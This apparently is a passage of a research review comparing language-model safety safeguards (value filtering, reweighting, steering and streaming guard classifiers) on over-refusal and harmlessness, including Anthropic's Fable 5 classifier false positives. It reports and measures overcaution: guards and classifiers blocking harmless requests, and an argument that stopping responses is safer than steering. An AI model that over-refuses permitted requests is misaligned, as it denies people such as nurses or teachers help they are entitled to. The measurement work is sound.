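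In theory, the filter could disturb fewer safe responses in ordinary use, where harmful responses are much rarer than in these datasets. If every prompt had a 99.9% chance of a safe response, the limit for an exact value function at c = 0.1 would be about 0.01%. The team did not test an estimated value function on ordinary traffic, so it is unknown whether one could come close to that limit.

Value filtering still preserved more of the original output than the alternatives. The team compared it with ARGS, exponential reweighting, and CARDS, which repeatedly proposes words and accepts them with a probability that depends on their value. All four methods used the same value estimates. The alternatives changed every response, and their outputs were less similar in meaning to the original model's at a given level of safety. The methods were closer on helpfulness, and the value filter had no advantage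 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

Filtering also tolerated errors in the estimates better than reweighting. An error affects the filter only if it moves a word across the threshold, whereas every error affects reweighting. When the team added random noise twice as large as the estimates' normal variation, about 94% of the filter's responses on HH-RLHF were still harmless, compared with 89% for reweighting. But noise can also push harmless words below the threshold, and the team did not report how many safe responses changed as a result.

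A weakness of the whole experiment is that the judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both labelled the training responses and graded the results, so the value network could have learned the judge's mistakes and received credit for them. The researchers agreed with the judge on 256 of 280 examples they checked.

Two of the judge's instructions also affect how to read the results. The judge had to label any response containing a slur as unsafe, even one that quoted the slur to explain why it is offensive, so changing such an explanation does not count as an unnecessary intervention. When grading helpfulness, it had to mark refusals and safe alternatives as unhelpful, even when the user asked for help with a crime. The fall in helpfulness from 50% to 42% on HH-RLHF therefore includes some refusals that most operators would want.

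The paper's examples show that the filter can make a response either safer or more harmful. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the original Mistral model began to give advice on planning a heist, while the filtered version turned to jewellery appraisal. But when someone asked how to make a crack pipe, the original model discouraged it, while the filtered version described how to construct one.

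### Usefulness on newer models

A guard can have a high over-refusal rate on a test such as XSTest but a very low one in everyday use, where few harmless questions sound harmful. If 1 request in 1,000 resembled an XSTest question and the guard blocked 60% of those but nothing else, it would wrongly block only 0.06% of all requests. The harm would fall almost entirely on people who ask such questions, such as nurses or chemistry teachers.

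Over-refusal rates also depend on the test and the protected model. Wang and colleagues compared FreoStream, their streaming check, with other guards on several over-refusal tests. The next table gives the share of harmless requests refused on two of them, OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject.

| Guard | OR-Bench-Hard, GPT-4o | OR-Bench-Hard, DeepSeek-R1 | FalseReject, GPT-4o | FalseReject, DeepSeek-R1 |
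|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 4 billion parameters | 53.0% | 30.1% | 21.4% | 12.6% |
| GuardReasoner, 1 billion | 10.2% | 43.6% | 27.4% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion | 22.7% | 28.3% | 10.8% | 6.2% |
| FreoStream, 0.6 billion | 11.6% | 24.4% | 9.1% | 5.4% |

GuardReasoner had the lowest refusal rate of the four guards on OR-Bench-Hard when it protected GPT-4o and the highest when it protected DeepSeek-R1, so an operator cannot choose a guard based on results from a different model. Wang and colleagues did not report how often the two models refused these questions without a guard, so the figures do not show how many refusals the guards added.

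Steering methods vary just as widely, as the earlier XSTest results for SafeInfer and SafeDecoding showed.

Accuracy on ordinary tasks is less of a problem for both approaches. A filter doesn't change the answers it passes, so it can lower an exam score only by blocking questions or answers. HERALD flagged between 0.3% and 0.6% of the exam questions in MMLU, so it could lower a model's score by at most 0.6 percentage points. SafeInfer's effect on MMLU was similarly small. But few exam questions resemble harmful requests, so we should expect small losses, and they are weak evidence of how either approach handles sensitive subjects.

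There is much less evidence on what people prefer. Einbinder and colleagues, Khanov and colleagues, and *Root Defense* all used language models to rate how useful the answers were. The rating instructions can determine the result. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) first steers Llama 3.1 towards a refusal and then, after about 25 tokens, towards a constructive alternative. Many users might prefer that to a bare refusal, but Einbinder and colleagues' judge would mark both as unhelpful.

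Most of these studies used small models or models that are now more than a year old. For the strongest models, the best evidence comes from the companies that run them. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable 5 models, and most blocked requests go to a less capable model instead of being refused. This fallback makes a false positive less harmful, since the user still gets an answer, though possibly a weaker one.

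False positives were a common complaint after Fable 5's release in June 2026. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users might see more of them while it refined its classifiers. It also agreed to make its safeguards on frontier AI development visible to users, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions.

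Anthropic updated its biology classifiers in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that fallbacks on biology questions fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, with the largest benefits for everyday health and educational questions. If the new classifiers still catch every harmful request that the old ones caught, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were false positives. This would be consistent with harmful requests being rare, in which case a 1% false positive rate can make about 91% of blocks mistaken. However, the percentage reduction does not show how many false positives remain or whether the new classifiers miss more harmful requests.

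### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares a modern output filter with steering on the same model. Wang and colleagues compared only filters, and Einbinder and colleagues compared only steering methods. The two groups also used different prompts and judges, so their figures cannot be combined into a ranking.

A value function would make a fair comparison relatively easy, because the same estimate can control either kind of safeguard. When the value falls below the threshold, a streaming check would stop the response, while a value filter would choose another word. Both would first intervene at the same point in the same responses, so they would disturb exactly the same share of safe ones. The calibration method would work equally well for both.

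Einbinder and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how many responses would be harmless if generation stopped whenever the value filter intervened. At the 5% limit on HH-RLHF, the filter intervened in about 126 of every 160 unsafe responses. Stopping those would have left about 34 unsafe responses per 1,000, so about 97% would have been harmless, compared with 83% under steering. The true figure would be somewhat lower because some stopped responses would already contain harmful text. Up to 42 safe responses per 1,000 would also have been cut off.

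On this estimate, stopping is much safer than steering at the same rate of unnecessary intervention. Steering could still be better for users if its redirected answers are good, but the existing data don't show whether they are. To find out, researchers would need to run a current model with stopping, with steering, and with no safeguard, on both ordinary requests and over-refusal tests. For harmless requests that triggered an intervention, people who know the subject would then rate the redirected answer against a refusal and a fallback model's answer.
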